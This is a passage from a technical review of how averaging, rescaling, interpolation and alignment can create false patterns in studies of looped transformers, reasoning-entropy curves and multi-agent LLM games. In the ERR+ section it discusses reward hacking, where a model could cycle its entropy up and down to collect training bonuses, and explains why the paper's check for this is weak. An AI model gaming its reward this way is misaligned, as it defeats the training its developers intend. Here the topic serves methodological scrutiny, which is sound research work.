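| 0.9 | Shrinks by 10% | None |
| −0.9 | Shrinks by 10% and switches sides | 2 loops |
| Complex pair with size 0.9 and angle 45° | Shrinks by 10% and turns by 45° | 8 loops |

A complex pair with angle $\theta$ in radians has a period of $2\pi/\theta$ loops. The spiral in the last row shrinks to 43% of its original size after one turn and to 3% after four.

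Yule's equation also has a complex pair of eigenvalues, with magnitude 0.9 and an angle of 30°, but continuing noise sustains its oscillation. Huginn's noise enters only at the start, so a spiral whose eigenvalues have magnitude below 1 dies out. A lasting orbit cannot stay close to a fixed point whose eigenvalues all have magnitude below 1.

Positive real eigenvalues produce no rotation, but the state's path can still bend. Suppose the state is the sum of two terms at right angles, and each loop multiplies one by 0.9 and the other by 0.6. The second term shrinks faster, so the path curves. PCA can exaggerate the bend because, if the first score falls steadily, the second must change sign at least twice, like the residuals from a fitted line.

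Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, measured a complex pair directly in a tiny network that decides whether its input is positive or negative. In some trials the input disappeared partway, and the network had to hold its decision. As Kim increased the input opposing that decision, a complex pair reached $0.9886 \pm 0.1504i$. The pair has size 1 and angle 0.151 radians, so a full turn takes about 42 loops. With a slightly stronger input, the state stayed within bounds but did not settle.

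A run of 32 loops would show only three quarters of such a turn, which could be mistaken for an arc. The orbit also could not be detected from the linear part of Kim's update, which had no eigenvalue larger than 0.90, so an analyst needs the Jacobian of the whole update.

### The angle between steps

The angle between successive steps can be measured in all dimensions. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model with three separate loops, around layer 4, layers 5 and 6, and layer 7. Within each loop the steps shrank quickly, typically over 5 to 10 repetitions. Late in training, the cosine between successive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, so each step turned about 49° to 60° from the one before.

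Pappone and colleagues describe the steps as increasingly orthogonal and the path as a spiral. But a cosine of 0.6 is far from orthogonal, since unrelated steps in the model's 768 dimensions would have cosines within about 0.04 of zero. Plain decay doesn't explain the angle well. Two terms that decay at different rates can produce a cosine of 0.6 for a while, but the slower term eventually dominates and the cosine approaches 1.

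However, the angle between neighboring steps can stay constant even if the path never comes back, because in many dimensions each step can turn in a new direction. Comparing steps further apart would distinguish such a path from a rotation. The table gives calculated cosines for rotation in one plane and for steps that follow AR(1) noise.

| Loops between the two steps | Rotation by 60° | AR(1) steps, φ = 0.5 |
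|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.02 |

Averaging over tokens adds another ambiguity. A mean cosine of 0.6 could come from 60% of tokens moving in straight lines and 40% turning at right angles.

The PCA plots cannot distinguish between the two processes in the table, because both are expected to produce arcs. Pappone and colleagues refitted the PCA for each sequence and found tight arcs within each loop, with larger jumps between loops. They compare the two scales by dividing each jump by the average step within the preceding loop. This ratio depends partly on the number of repetitions, because steps shrink and more repetitions therefore lower the average.

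They used the spiral to design a rule that stops the loop early when the difference between neighboring steps is small twice in a row. Loosening the rule's threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss in prediction quality, while a rule based on step size lost quality at loose thresholds.

This success doesn't confirm the spiral, because in an exact spiral the size of the difference between neighboring steps is a constant multiple of the step size. The two rules would then differ only in their thresholds and in whether they require two small values. Pappone and colleagues note that their evidence is observational and comes from one small model.

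### How common orbits are

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, counted the tokens that fail to settle. They ran 128 loops for every token in the GSM8K test set of grade-school math problems and computed the cosine between each state and the final one. They then classified each series of cosines:

1. If at least 90% of the cosines are 0.95 or higher, the token has reached a fixed point.
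2. Otherwise, subtract a fitted straight line, taper the ends and compute the spectrum. If the tallest peak corresponds to a swing of at least 0.05 and at least two cycles, the token is in an orbit.
3. If it is not in an orbit but the fitted line rises by more than 0.05 over the series, the token is a slider.
4. Any remaining token is unknown.

The results for Huginn depended on the text placed before each question:

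| Text before the question | Not at a fixed point | Orbits | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Short math instruction | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Long description of a persona | 0.14% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

With the long persona, which Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, 2.8% of the questions contained at least one token that did not settle. Padding of the same length had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase. In a version of Llama converted to use loops, the share of such tokens rounded to zero with every prompt.

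The method counts only large, lasting orbits. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18°, so a state that keeps circling within 18° of its final position counts as fixed. A state that spirals for a dozen loops and then settles also counts as fixed. The method requires two cycles because subtracting a line often leaves a single broad wave, which could be mistaken for an orbit.

The slider label is weaker evidence of a steady direction, because a random walk in many dimensions would also count as a slider. The cosine between the walk's current state and its final state rises from near 0 to 1.

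Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the percentages depend significantly on this choice. They also suspect that the method misclassifies some orbits as unknown. Under all the settings they tried, tokens that did not settle were rare, and the long persona made them more common.

Recording the state after every layer, instead of once per loop, introduces a different cycle. Once the whole block reaches a fixed point, each layer produces the same output on every loop, so a block of four layers gives a series that repeats every four values. This cycle is real, but it appears because further loops no longer change the result. Blayney and colleagues found such cycles in three of four models, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

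Some randomly initialized blocks of 16 layers oscillated from one loop to the next instead of reaching a fixed point, so an orbit in a trained model is not, by itself, evidence of a learned computation.

### A cycle set by the input

One small model has an orbit whose period matches its task. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, trained it on parity, which means deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The model answers after $n$ loops for a string of $n$ digits. On the 40-digit input 0101…, hidden states four loops apart had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

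This cosine uses the full hidden state, so PCA cannot have produced it. By itself it is weak evidence of a cycle, because a slowly changing state has high cosines at every lag. Kaissis and colleagues found stronger evidence when they sorted the states into four clusters. After a brief start, the model moved through the clusters in a nearly fixed order, changing cluster at almost every loop, whereas a slowly drifting state would stay in one cluster for many loops.

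The input can explain the period if the model takes in one digit per loop. The running parity of 0101… repeats every four digits (0, 1, 1, 0), and the current digit and running parity together have four combinations, one for each cluster. The same reasoning predicts a period of 2 for a string of ones and 3 for a repeated 011, which would be simple to test.

Kaissis and colleagues also tested whether the clusters contain the answer by replacing the model's output layer with a table that assigns a parity to each cluster. The table gave the right answer for all new alternating inputs, including strings longer than any in training, and for about 93% of ordinary 40-digit test inputs, compared with 50% for guessing.

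Their evidence for a loop counter in a larger model is less convincing. In a looped chat model with 328 million parameters, they measured how strongly training examples influence each loop. The influence rose almost geometrically toward the last loop, however many loops the model ran. They suggest that the state contains a loop counter, as Geiping and colleagues suggested for sliders.

A converging loop would produce the same curve without a counter. A change made in an early loop passes through every later loop before it affects the output, and each one shrinks it. If the last loop accounts for half the total influence, as it often did, each loop multiplies the change by 0.5. In three other models converted to use loops, Blayney and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of the linear part was between 0.45 and 0.52.

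### Whether the motion does useful work

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, altered the oscillations in two non-language models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. They located fixed points that correspond to correct solutions and computed the Jacobian at those points. They kept only the cases in which the slowest-decaying term oscillated, so their results describe how such oscillations behave but not how common they are.

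In FPRM, the median angle was 179.7°, so the state switched sides at almost every update. In HRM, it was 3.9°, which gives a period of about 92 updates. HRM typically settled after 32 updates (768 layer evaluations), during which the spiral would turn by only about 125°. This would look like an arc on a plot, although the eigenvalues show a real rotation.

Near a solution, the oscillation delayed settling. When Park and Rusch removed the oscillating part of the state once and then let the model continue as usual, it settled sooner and gave the same answer. The median settling time fell from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. The time saved closely matched the prediction from the Jacobian.

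The oscillation may be useful before the model's answer stabilizes. Halving FPRM's alternating movement starting before its answer stabilized lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing the same amount of movement in a non-oscillating direction lowered accuracy by 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0 to 2.8). Halving the alternating movement after the answer had stabilized had no effect. Because the two intervals overlap, the evidence that oscillation matters more than other movement is only suggestive.

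Networks can solve the same task without this kind of orbit. Kim trained ten networks that differed only in their initial weights. All ten reached perfect accuracy, but only one developed the orbit.

A state that keeps moving can also make a model's answers unreliable. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) shows a maze-solving model whose state repeatedly traces a loop in the first two principal components while its answer alternates between right and wrong. The share of variance in those two components would be a poor test for an orbit, because a random walk also has 76% of its variance there. Inui and colleagues use PCA only to display the path. They count a state as settled if its relative change stays below 0.05 throughout the last 64 updates. This criterion detects motion but does not distinguish orbits from drifts.

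By that criterion, 14.7% of the maze runs did not settle, and the answer kept changing in 83% of those. Inui and colleagues then averaged the model's outputs along the whole path and retrained only the part that converts the state into an answer. Averaging over many cycles cancels an oscillation, as a ten-step moving average removes a ten-step cycle. The states moved exactly as before, but the share of unsettled runs with a changing answer fell to 24.5%, and the share with a stable correct answer rose from 16% to 52%.

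## Averages over rollouts of different lengths

Reasoning rollouts differ in length because each one ends when the model stops writing. To compare correct rollouts with incorrect ones, researchers usually score each token or step, smooth the scores, rescale every rollout's length to run from 0% to 100%, and average the scores across rollouts. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) reviews many studies in which falling entropy is associated with correct answers.

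Each of these operations can create a slope, a plateau or a gap between two groups. Differences in length make this worse, because incorrect rollouts are usually longer than correct ones. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median incorrect rollout was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark.

### Rescaling to percentages

Suppose the entropy of every rollout is 1.0 until it drops suddenly to 0.2, and the drops are spread evenly between 20% and 80% of the way through. The average across rollouts then falls in a straight line from 1.0 at the 20% point to 0.2 at the 80% point. At 50% the average is 0.6, although no rollout has that entropy at any point.

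Rescaling rollouts to a common length can also make two groups look different when they behave identically token by token. If every rollout starts with 300 tokens of high entropy, this opening takes up 10% of a 3,000-token rollout and 2.5% of a 12,000-token one. If the correct rollouts are the shorter ones, their average entropy stays high over four times as much of the rescaled axis.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, used rescaling to look for phases of reasoning. They collected solutions to 100 olympiad-level problems from 15 models. GPT-5 then assigned each sentence to one of eight categories, including Read, Explore, Implement, Verify and Monitor (comments on the model's own progress). It agreed with human labels on 86% of 7,067 test sentences. Li and colleagues cut each solution into 25 bins with equal numbers of tokens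 and calculated how each category's tokens were spread over the bins:

$$\tilde f_{c,b} = \frac{\text{tokens of category } c \text{ in bin } b}{\text{all tokens of category } c \text{ in the solution}}.$$

On average, reading and analysis came early, implementation peaked in the middle, and verification increased toward the end. Li and colleagues call this pattern a "cognitive heartbeat". Binning alone did not create the order, because if the categories had no relation to position, each bin would hold about 4% of each category's tokens and the curves would be flat.

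The shapes of the curves are weaker evidence. Implementation makes up about 36% of the tokens in the reasoning models. If each solution contained it as one unbroken block at a random position, the average would still rise, level off between 36% and 64% of the way through, and fall, because a block cannot extend past either end. The formula also weights every solution equally, so one with a single Monitor sentence counts as much as one with twenty. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 142 Monitor tokens per solution, less than half of one bin.

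These curves pass through their three phases only once, so they don't repeat as a heartbeat does. Averaging would hide any loops that occur at different times in different solutions. Li and colleagues looked for loops in the unbinned sequences. They measured how well each pattern distinguished reasoning models from other models, using the mutual information between the type of model and whether the pattern occurred at all. The pair Explore–Monitor had the highest score, 0.25.

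A difference in length alone could produce such a score. Suppose a pair occurs at random once per 2,000 tokens in both groups. The pair would appear in 39% of 1,000-token solutions and 99% of 10,000-token ones, which gives a mutual information of 0.26 with natural logarithms. The share of tokens spent on exploration is better evidence of a difference, because it does not grow with length in this way. That share was 9–14% in the reasoning models and under 3% in the others.

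Li and colleagues also predicted correctness from these features in 500 solutions by five models. Moving from Explore to Monitor was associated with correct answers, and a large share of exploration was associated with wrong ones. The regression included total length, so length alone is a less likely explanation, but it did not control for problem difficulty. No experiment tested whether changing the order of the phases affects accuracy.

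### Interpolated points

To average rollouts with different numbers of steps, researchers often draw straight lines between the steps and read off a fixed number of points. With six steps and 21 points, 15 of the points are weighted averages of the steps on either side. If the six values are white noise, the 21 points have a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.91, similar to that of a ten-step moving average. The 21 points give no more precise an estimate of the rollout's mean than the original six values.

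Interpolation also narrows error bands unevenly. A point interpolated halfway between two independent values has half their variance. The first and last points are always original values, so the ends of an averaged curve are noisier than the middle.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) present PLaT, a model that reasons in a series of hidden vectors. A separate decoder can turn each vector into a few words. They measured the entropy of the first word the decoder would produce from each vector, and averaged the results over 1,318 math questions. Each question had between one and eight vectors, and they interpolated its entropy values to 20 points. They warn that these points do not represent 20 independent reasoning steps. A question with one vector contributes a flat line to the average, and a question with two contributes a straight line between its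 two values.

The plot also shows three other methods, interpolated to 21 points. Those curves come from older measurements that used different kinds of probabilities, so Wang and colleagues offer them only as descriptive references. A gap between the curves could come from this difference in measurement.

Repeated sampling gives evidence about PLaT's uncertainty without interpolation. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, PLaT solved 36% of grade-school problems on the first try and 81% within 128 tries. CODI, another hidden-reasoning method, solved 55% and 72%. PLaT's answers therefore cover more possibilities, but this does not show how its entropy changes during reasoning. Wang and colleagues leave interventions on the hidden vectors to future work.

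A smooth curve can be interpolated from only a few steps. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) interpolated solutions that averaged 3.9 to 5.8 steps, depending on the dataset, after removing the last step of each. The averaged entropy of correct solutions ended lower than that of incorrect ones for all five models and all four datasets. However, the drop in entropy at a single step ranked a correct step above a first incorrect step only 49–53% of the time, where chance is 50%.

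These results are compatible because the single-step test excluded everything after the first error, while the curves included it. The correct and incorrect solutions also came from different mixes of problems. The gap between the curves could therefore come from what follows an error or from harder problems, so it does not show that entropy can be used to detect an error when it occurs.

### Aligning rollouts on their sharpest drop

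Aligning rollouts on an event avoids blurring sudden changes, but choosing the event from the scores being averaged creates a sudden change in the average. In 100 values of white noise, the largest is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Aligning many such series on their largest values and averaging them gives a peak of that height, with values close to the mean on either side. In persistent noise, the peak has sloping sides and looks more like a real event.

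Aligning random walks on their largest single-step drop can turn a gradual decline into two plateaus. Suppose each walk has 100 steps, with noise of standard deviation 1 and a steady decline of 0.025 per step. The plain average of many such walks is a straight line that falls by 2.5. When the walks are aligned on their largest drops, the average is flat, falls by about 2.5 in one step, and is flat again.

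Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report this shape. They interrupted rollouts at regular intervals, prompted the model for an answer, and measured the entropy of the answer's tokens. For 100 problems in math, science, logic and coding, they aligned the rollouts at the sharpest decrease and interpolated both steps and entropies to a common scale. The average showed a high plateau, an abrupt drop and a low plateau. They conclude that reasoning switches from an "uncertainty region" to a "confidence region". The aligned average cannot establish this, since a gradual decline with noise would give much the same picture. (A random walk is only a rough null model here, because entropy cannot fall below zero.)

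The accuracy of the forced answers is better evidence. It was below 20% before the drop in entropy and rose sharply to above 60% after it. Xu and colleagues aligned the rollouts on entropy, not accuracy, so the alignment did not guarantee this jump. The jump shows that the sharpest drop in entropy tends to come near the point where the model finds its answer.

They also show six rollouts without averaging, and each has the two plateaus. But in a larger set of rollouts by a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME 2025 math competition, only 36% entered the low-entropy region and stayed there. Another 63% entered but left at least once, and 1% never entered.

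The 63% is consistent with a single switch, because one stray value is enough to put a rollout in that group. If a settled rollout had a 2% chance of a stray value at each measurement, 64% of rollouts would have at least one in 50 measurements. But many of the reversals seem real. In this group, stopping at the first confident answer lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 41.0%, so the model often had not yet settled when its entropy first dipped.

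Xu and colleagues' own stopping rule, which adds up evidence over many measurements, lost only 1.5 points in the same group. Across three models and three benchmarks, it shortened rollouts from about 13,800 to 12,400 tokens on average and lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 63.1%. This shows that a long stretch of low entropy is a fairly safe signal to stop. It is weak evidence of how abruptly the stretch begins, because the thresholds correspond to a wait of roughly 40 to 95 measurements, or 5,000 to 12,000 tokens at 128 tokens per measurement. The rule would also work if entropy fell gradually and then stayed low.

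Entropy can be low even when the answer is wrong. On AIME 2025, Xu and colleagues found that rollouts that settled on wrong answers averaged 19,210 tokens, compared with 7,516 for those that settled on correct ones. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) measured the entropy of eight sampled answers at each point where it cut off the reasoning. Entropy fell along very similar curves across models and difficulty levels, and ended low whether or not the final answer was correct.

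An entropy curve also doesn't show which answer the model favors. A model that moves from 90% confidence in one answer to 90% confidence in another can have the same entropy before and after, so a flat stretch of the curve may hide a switch between answers. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) proves more generally that different sequences of answer probabilities can share an entropy curve.

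### Which rollouts remain at late positions

Plotting against token position instead of percentages keeps the original time scale, but short rollouts drop out of the average as they end. Suppose half of the rollouts have 2,000 tokens and a constant entropy of 0.3, and the other half have 8,000 tokens and a constant entropy of 0.5. The average jumps from 0.4 to 0.5 after token 2,000, even though entropy doesn't change within any rollout.

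Real rollouts have the features that cause this artifact. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared correct rollouts by the same model on the same problem and found that the longer ones had higher mean entropy than the shortest, by 0.03 to 0.07 on three math benchmarks. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that incorrect rollouts had substantially more segments than correct ones, with a long tail. Averages at late positions therefore cover a small, unrepresentative group of rollouts.

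*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead aligns rollouts at their final token and leaves missing positions out of the average. This suits questions about how rollouts end, but it moves the problem to the other side of the plot, because only long rollouts have values thousands of tokens before the end. The paper also uses fixed-size windows to separate the effect of position from the effect of the amount of text analyzed.

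Measures that seem unrelated to length can also depend on it. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.81, where chance is 0.5. After *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) removed the part of the count that length predicts, the score was 0.47.

Comparing rollouts of similar length on the same problem removes much of this confusion, but they may still differ in other ways. *U-Space* varied length directly by keeping a question and its answer fixed and inserting longer and longer counting sequences before the answer. Scores that average over tokens, including mean entropy and DeepConf's confidence, moved toward the value typical of the counting text. Filler that has no bearing on the answer can therefore make a long rollout score as more or less certain.

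### Running means and the ERR+ curves

The term "running mean" can refer to an average over a moving window or to an average of everything so far. A cumulative mean remembers the start of the rollout. If entropy is 1.3 for the first 100 tokens and 0.3 from then on, the cumulative mean at any later token $t$ is

$$0.3 + \frac{100}{t}.$$

The cumulative mean of entropy is 0.5 at token 500, 0.4 at token 1,000 and 0.32 at token 5,000. It keeps falling even though per-token entropy has been flat since token 100. A cumulative mean of white noise also drifts, and its values at different steps have the same correlations as those of a random walk.

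In *ERR+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) base a training method on running-mean entropy curves from AIME 2024. For one problem, the correct rollout's curve fell after an initial phase, while the incorrect rollout's curve stayed high. For the whole benchmark, they drew 16 random samples of rollouts, averaged the correct and incorrect ones separately, and found a sharper decline in the correct group.

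The paper does not specify whether these means are windowed or cumulative. It reports a smoothing width of σ = 40 and curves with 501 points. The σ suggests smoothing with a bell-shaped window, which could have been applied to either kind of mean. It is also unclear whether the width is measured in tokens or in curve points. If it is 40 tokens, a sudden drop would spread over about 100 tokens, under 1% of a 13,000-token rollout. If it is 40 of the 501 points, the drop would spread over about 20% of the rollout.

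If the means are cumulative, length alone could produce the sharper decline. With the entropy values above, the curve of a 3,000-token rollout falls from 0.63 to 0.33 between 10% and 100% of its length, while that of a 12,000-token rollout falls only from 0.38 to 0.31. However, the longer rollout's curve would then be below the shorter one's, so length does not explain an incorrect rollout whose curve stays high. Some of the reported difference probably reflects real differences in entropy.

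Those differences may come from the problems, because correct rollouts come mostly from problems that are easy for the model. Drawing 16 random samples from the same pool does not change that. Jiang and colleagues did not match rollouts by length or by problem in the benchmark-wide comparison.

They describe the finding as more frequent and larger drops in entropy from one token to the next. The curves cannot show this, because smoothing removes token-to-token changes. The total size of such drops is also weak evidence of whether entropy declines overall. In any series, the total drops minus the total rises equals the first value minus the last, so a long, jagged series has large totals of both even if it ends at the value where it started.

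This identity weakens a check against reward hacking, in which a model would raise and lower its entropy just to collect rewards for the drops. Jiang and colleagues report that total rises stayed about equal to total drops during training, but they would be about equal in any long rollout, with or without such cycles. The number of switches between rising and falling entropy was 1,013 per rollout with standard training and 610 with ERR+. Responses were also shorter with ERR+, at 1,324 tokens instead of 2,281, so the rate of switches per token was slightly higher, at 0.46 instead of 0.44.

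The training results do not depend on the curves. The first phase of ERR+ adds a bonus for entropy drops to the reward for a correct answer, and the second rewards answers that are shorter than others to the same problem. In the best of four runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 68.4% across five benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for GRPO, the standard method. The mean of the four runs was 66.1%. Average length fell from 7,240 to 5,450 tokens. Three other models also scored 2.3 to 3.1 points higher with ERR+ than with GRPO.

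It is unclear whether the entropy bonus caused these gains. The bonus is 0.3 times the total of the entropy drops, divided by the logarithm of the rollout's length. The total reward is capped at 1.5, which leaves at most 0.5 for the bonus. Before training, the model's rollouts averaged 6.5 drops of more than 0.5 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) per 100 tokens. In a 1,000-token rollout, those drops alone would produce a bonus of at least 1.4, nearly three times the limit.

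With the published formula, almost every correct rollout would thus receive the same maximum reward, and differences in entropy would have no effect on training. But the code may differ from the formula. Replacing the logarithm with a square root reportedly lowered accuracy to 53.3%, even though most rollouts would still receive the maximum reward or close to it. A run with a constant bonus of 0.5 for every correct answer would show whether it matters that drops in entropy are rewarded.

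## Oscillation and drift across turns and rounds

A conversation or repeated game gives one value per turn, often for only ten turns. But researchers can rerun it hundreds of times, so evidence of oscillation can come from many short series instead of one long one.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of agents play ten-round games, choosing A or B each round. Half of the pairs first exchanged short, non-binding messages, which economists call cheap talk. The study covered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four games and six descriptions of the situation, such as a business deal or a team project. It ran 100 pairs for each combination of model, game and description, both with and without messages, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

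On average, agents switched from their previous action 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of 96 comparisons and increased it in five, all of them in games described as social or team situations.

### A limit on random switching

Suppose an agent chooses A with a fixed probability $p$ in every round, whatever happened before. It switches when it plays A and then B, or B and then A, so its expected switching rate is

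$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

This is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals one half. Averaging over agents with different values of $p$ cannot raise the rate above one half.

A single ten-round game can exceed the limit by chance. It has nine opportunities to switch, and at $p = 1/2$ each is a coin toss, so half of such games have five or more switches and one in 512 has all nine. This variation averages out over many games. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B had a switching rate of 94.4% across 2,400 pairs. Even if each pair counts as a single observation, the standard error is at most about 1 percentage point, so the rate is more than 40 standard errors above the limit. Of the Qwen agents, 91.5% switched at every opportunity, compared with at most 0.2% expected under random choice.

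The switching rate is closely related to autocorrelation. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the rate is the average squared difference between neighboring actions, which gives

$$S = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho_1),$$

where $\rho_1$ is the lag-1 autocorrelation. A rate above one half therefore requires a negative $\rho_1$, whatever the value of $p$.

The limit assumes that $p$ stays fixed. If it changes from $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$, the expected rate is

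$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - (1-2p_t)(1-2p_{t+1})\right],$$

which exceeds one half only if the two probabilities are on opposite sides of one half. A slow drift crosses that line once, so it cannot explain constant switching.

A switching rate below one half is hard to interpret unless we know how often the agent chose A. The table compares each switching rate with the rate expected from random choices with the published share of A. These random rates are slightly too high if agents differed in their preference for A.

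| Model and game | No messages: observed | No messages: random | Messages: observed | Messages: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Harmony | 99.8% | 50.0% | 9.3% | 10.6% |
| Granite, Harmony | 92.7% | 49.8% | 15.5% | 25.5% |
| Falcon, Prisoner's Dilemma | 52.3% | 41.6% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemma, Harmony | 13.4% | 12.8% | 11.0% | 11.3% |

With messages, Qwen stopped alternating in Harmony. It switched actions about as often as an agent that chose A with 94% probability each round, independently of its earlier choices, so the low switching rate reflects a strong preference for A more than any memory of the last action. Gemma's choices in Harmony were close to independent from round to round, with or without messages.

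The alternation was not a turn-taking strategy. In Harmony, A gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does, yet 73% of the Qwen pairs that alternated perfectly switched together between both playing A and both playing B. Copying the partner's last action cannot produce this pattern either, because two agents that start with the same action would repeat it forever. Lorè and colleagues suggest the models may avoid repeating their most recent output, but they did not vary how the prompt presents earlier rounds, which would be needed to test this.

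In 60 Prisoner's Dilemma games with messages, they removed one direction from Qwen's residual stream at layer 22 each time the model chose an action. Switching between actions rose from 6% to 70%. This is above the limit for random choice, so the change brought back alternation rather than just making the choices noisier. They did not remove random directions for comparison, so it is unclear whether removing another direction would have the same effect.

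An earlier measure of stability could miss alternation entirely. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026) averaged cooperation over about 200 agents in each of ten rounds, fitted a smooth curve to the averages and measured instability by the deviations from it. If half the agents play ABAB and the other half BABA, the average is 50% in every round, so the measured instability is zero. For Qwen in a Prisoner's Dilemma described as a team situation, messages had no significant effect on this measure, but they did have a significant effect on the switching rate in the later study.

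### Cycles from feedback and instructions

Some oscillations are real but follow directly from the rules of the task. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked groups of ten agents to reach a hidden total. Each agent proposed a number from 0 to 50 without seeing the others' numbers, and the group learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. The prompt recommended binary search, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.

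Suppose the target is 137 and all ten agents follow this advice exactly. They guess 25 each, for a sum of 250, and then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14. The last two guesses give sums of 130 and 140. No whole number lies between 13 and 14, so the group can only alternate between them. Each agent corrects the whole group's error as if it were acting alone, so the group overshoots.

Riedl simulated agents that follow binary search mechanically, and they oscillated too, succeeding only when the target was divisible by the group size. Oscillation in a group of language models is therefore not evidence of complex social behavior. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents mostly failed to stop oscillating. Riedl attributes this to the model's weaker reasoning about other agents, but simply obeying the prompt would have had the same result.

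Subtracting the simulated agents' behavior also changed another of the study's findings. Riedl measured synergy, the information about two agents' next guesses that is available only from their current guesses taken together. In one robustness check, Riedl removed straight-line trends and found significant synergy in groups with plain instructions ($p = 0.0004$) but not in groups whose members had personas and instructions to think about the others ($p = 0.99$). When Riedl instead subtracted the simulated agents' behavior, only the second kind of group showed significant synergy ($p = 0.025$).

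Repeated paraphrasing produces a two-step cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. They scored periodicity as 1 minus the average normalized edit distance between texts two rounds apart, so 1 means the texts were identical and 0 means they were completely different. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60.

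Texts two rounds apart were more alike than texts from neighboring rounds. This is better evidence for a cycle than a score of 1, which a text that never changes would also get. Even when the prompt required varied grammar, texts two rounds apart differed by only 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase.

The instructions explain much of the two-round cycle. Each new text must differ from the last one but keep its meaning, and the text from two rounds back already does both. When Wang and colleagues required the new text to differ from that one too, the cycle lengthened to three rounds, as this explanation predicts. The procedure also encouraged repetition by keeping the most probable of ten candidates each time, and choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle. In their translation experiment, the task itself imposed a two-step alternation between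 languages.

The software around an agent (its scaffold) can also impose a loop. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and told them to do what they wanted. The scaffold fed each cycle's output into the next through a "reflection and plan" template. Szeider reports that loops of reflection and planning emerged spontaneously in all 18 runs, but the template alone could produce them. Repeating the runs with a neutral template would show whether the loops persist.

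The differences between models are stronger evidence, because every model had the same scaffold. GPT-5 and o3 built projects in all three of their runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 explored philosophical questions about its own nature in all three. If the 18 labels were shuffled among the runs, three or more of the six models would have all their runs in one category only about 1% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since Szeider derived the three categories from the same runs.

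### Unrelated series that drift together

Drift causes a different error, in which two unrelated series appear to be linked. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both series fell for most of the period, and their correlation was 0.95. By the ordinary test, the odds against such a value arising by chance were many millions to one.

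Yule explained the effect with two slow sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle, but over a short stretch each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is most often close to +1 or −1.

He then drew numbered cards and counters to build unrelated series and correlated them ten values at a time, the length of the games above. Some series were white noise and some were random walks. A third kind was smoother still, because its steps were themselves moving sums of noise. With ten independent pairs, a correlation beyond ±0.63 counts as significant at the 5% level. Yule's published counts give approximately these shares:

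| Type of series | Beyond ±0.63 | Beyond ±0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 4% | 1% |
| Random walk | 28% | 12% |
| Running sum of smoothed noise | 76% | 58% |

Neuroscientists face the same problem, because neural activity drifts during a recording. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study of this error, in which Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Correcting for the number of neurons tested does not solve the problem, because the correction assumes that each test is valid.

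Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten drifting neurons and an unrelated behavior over 200 trials. A standard regression test found a significant relationship between them in all 1,000 simulations. Harris argues that people misunderstand correlation between time series, which should mean a relationship that holds across repetitions of the experiment. A relationship across time points within one session does not establish that.

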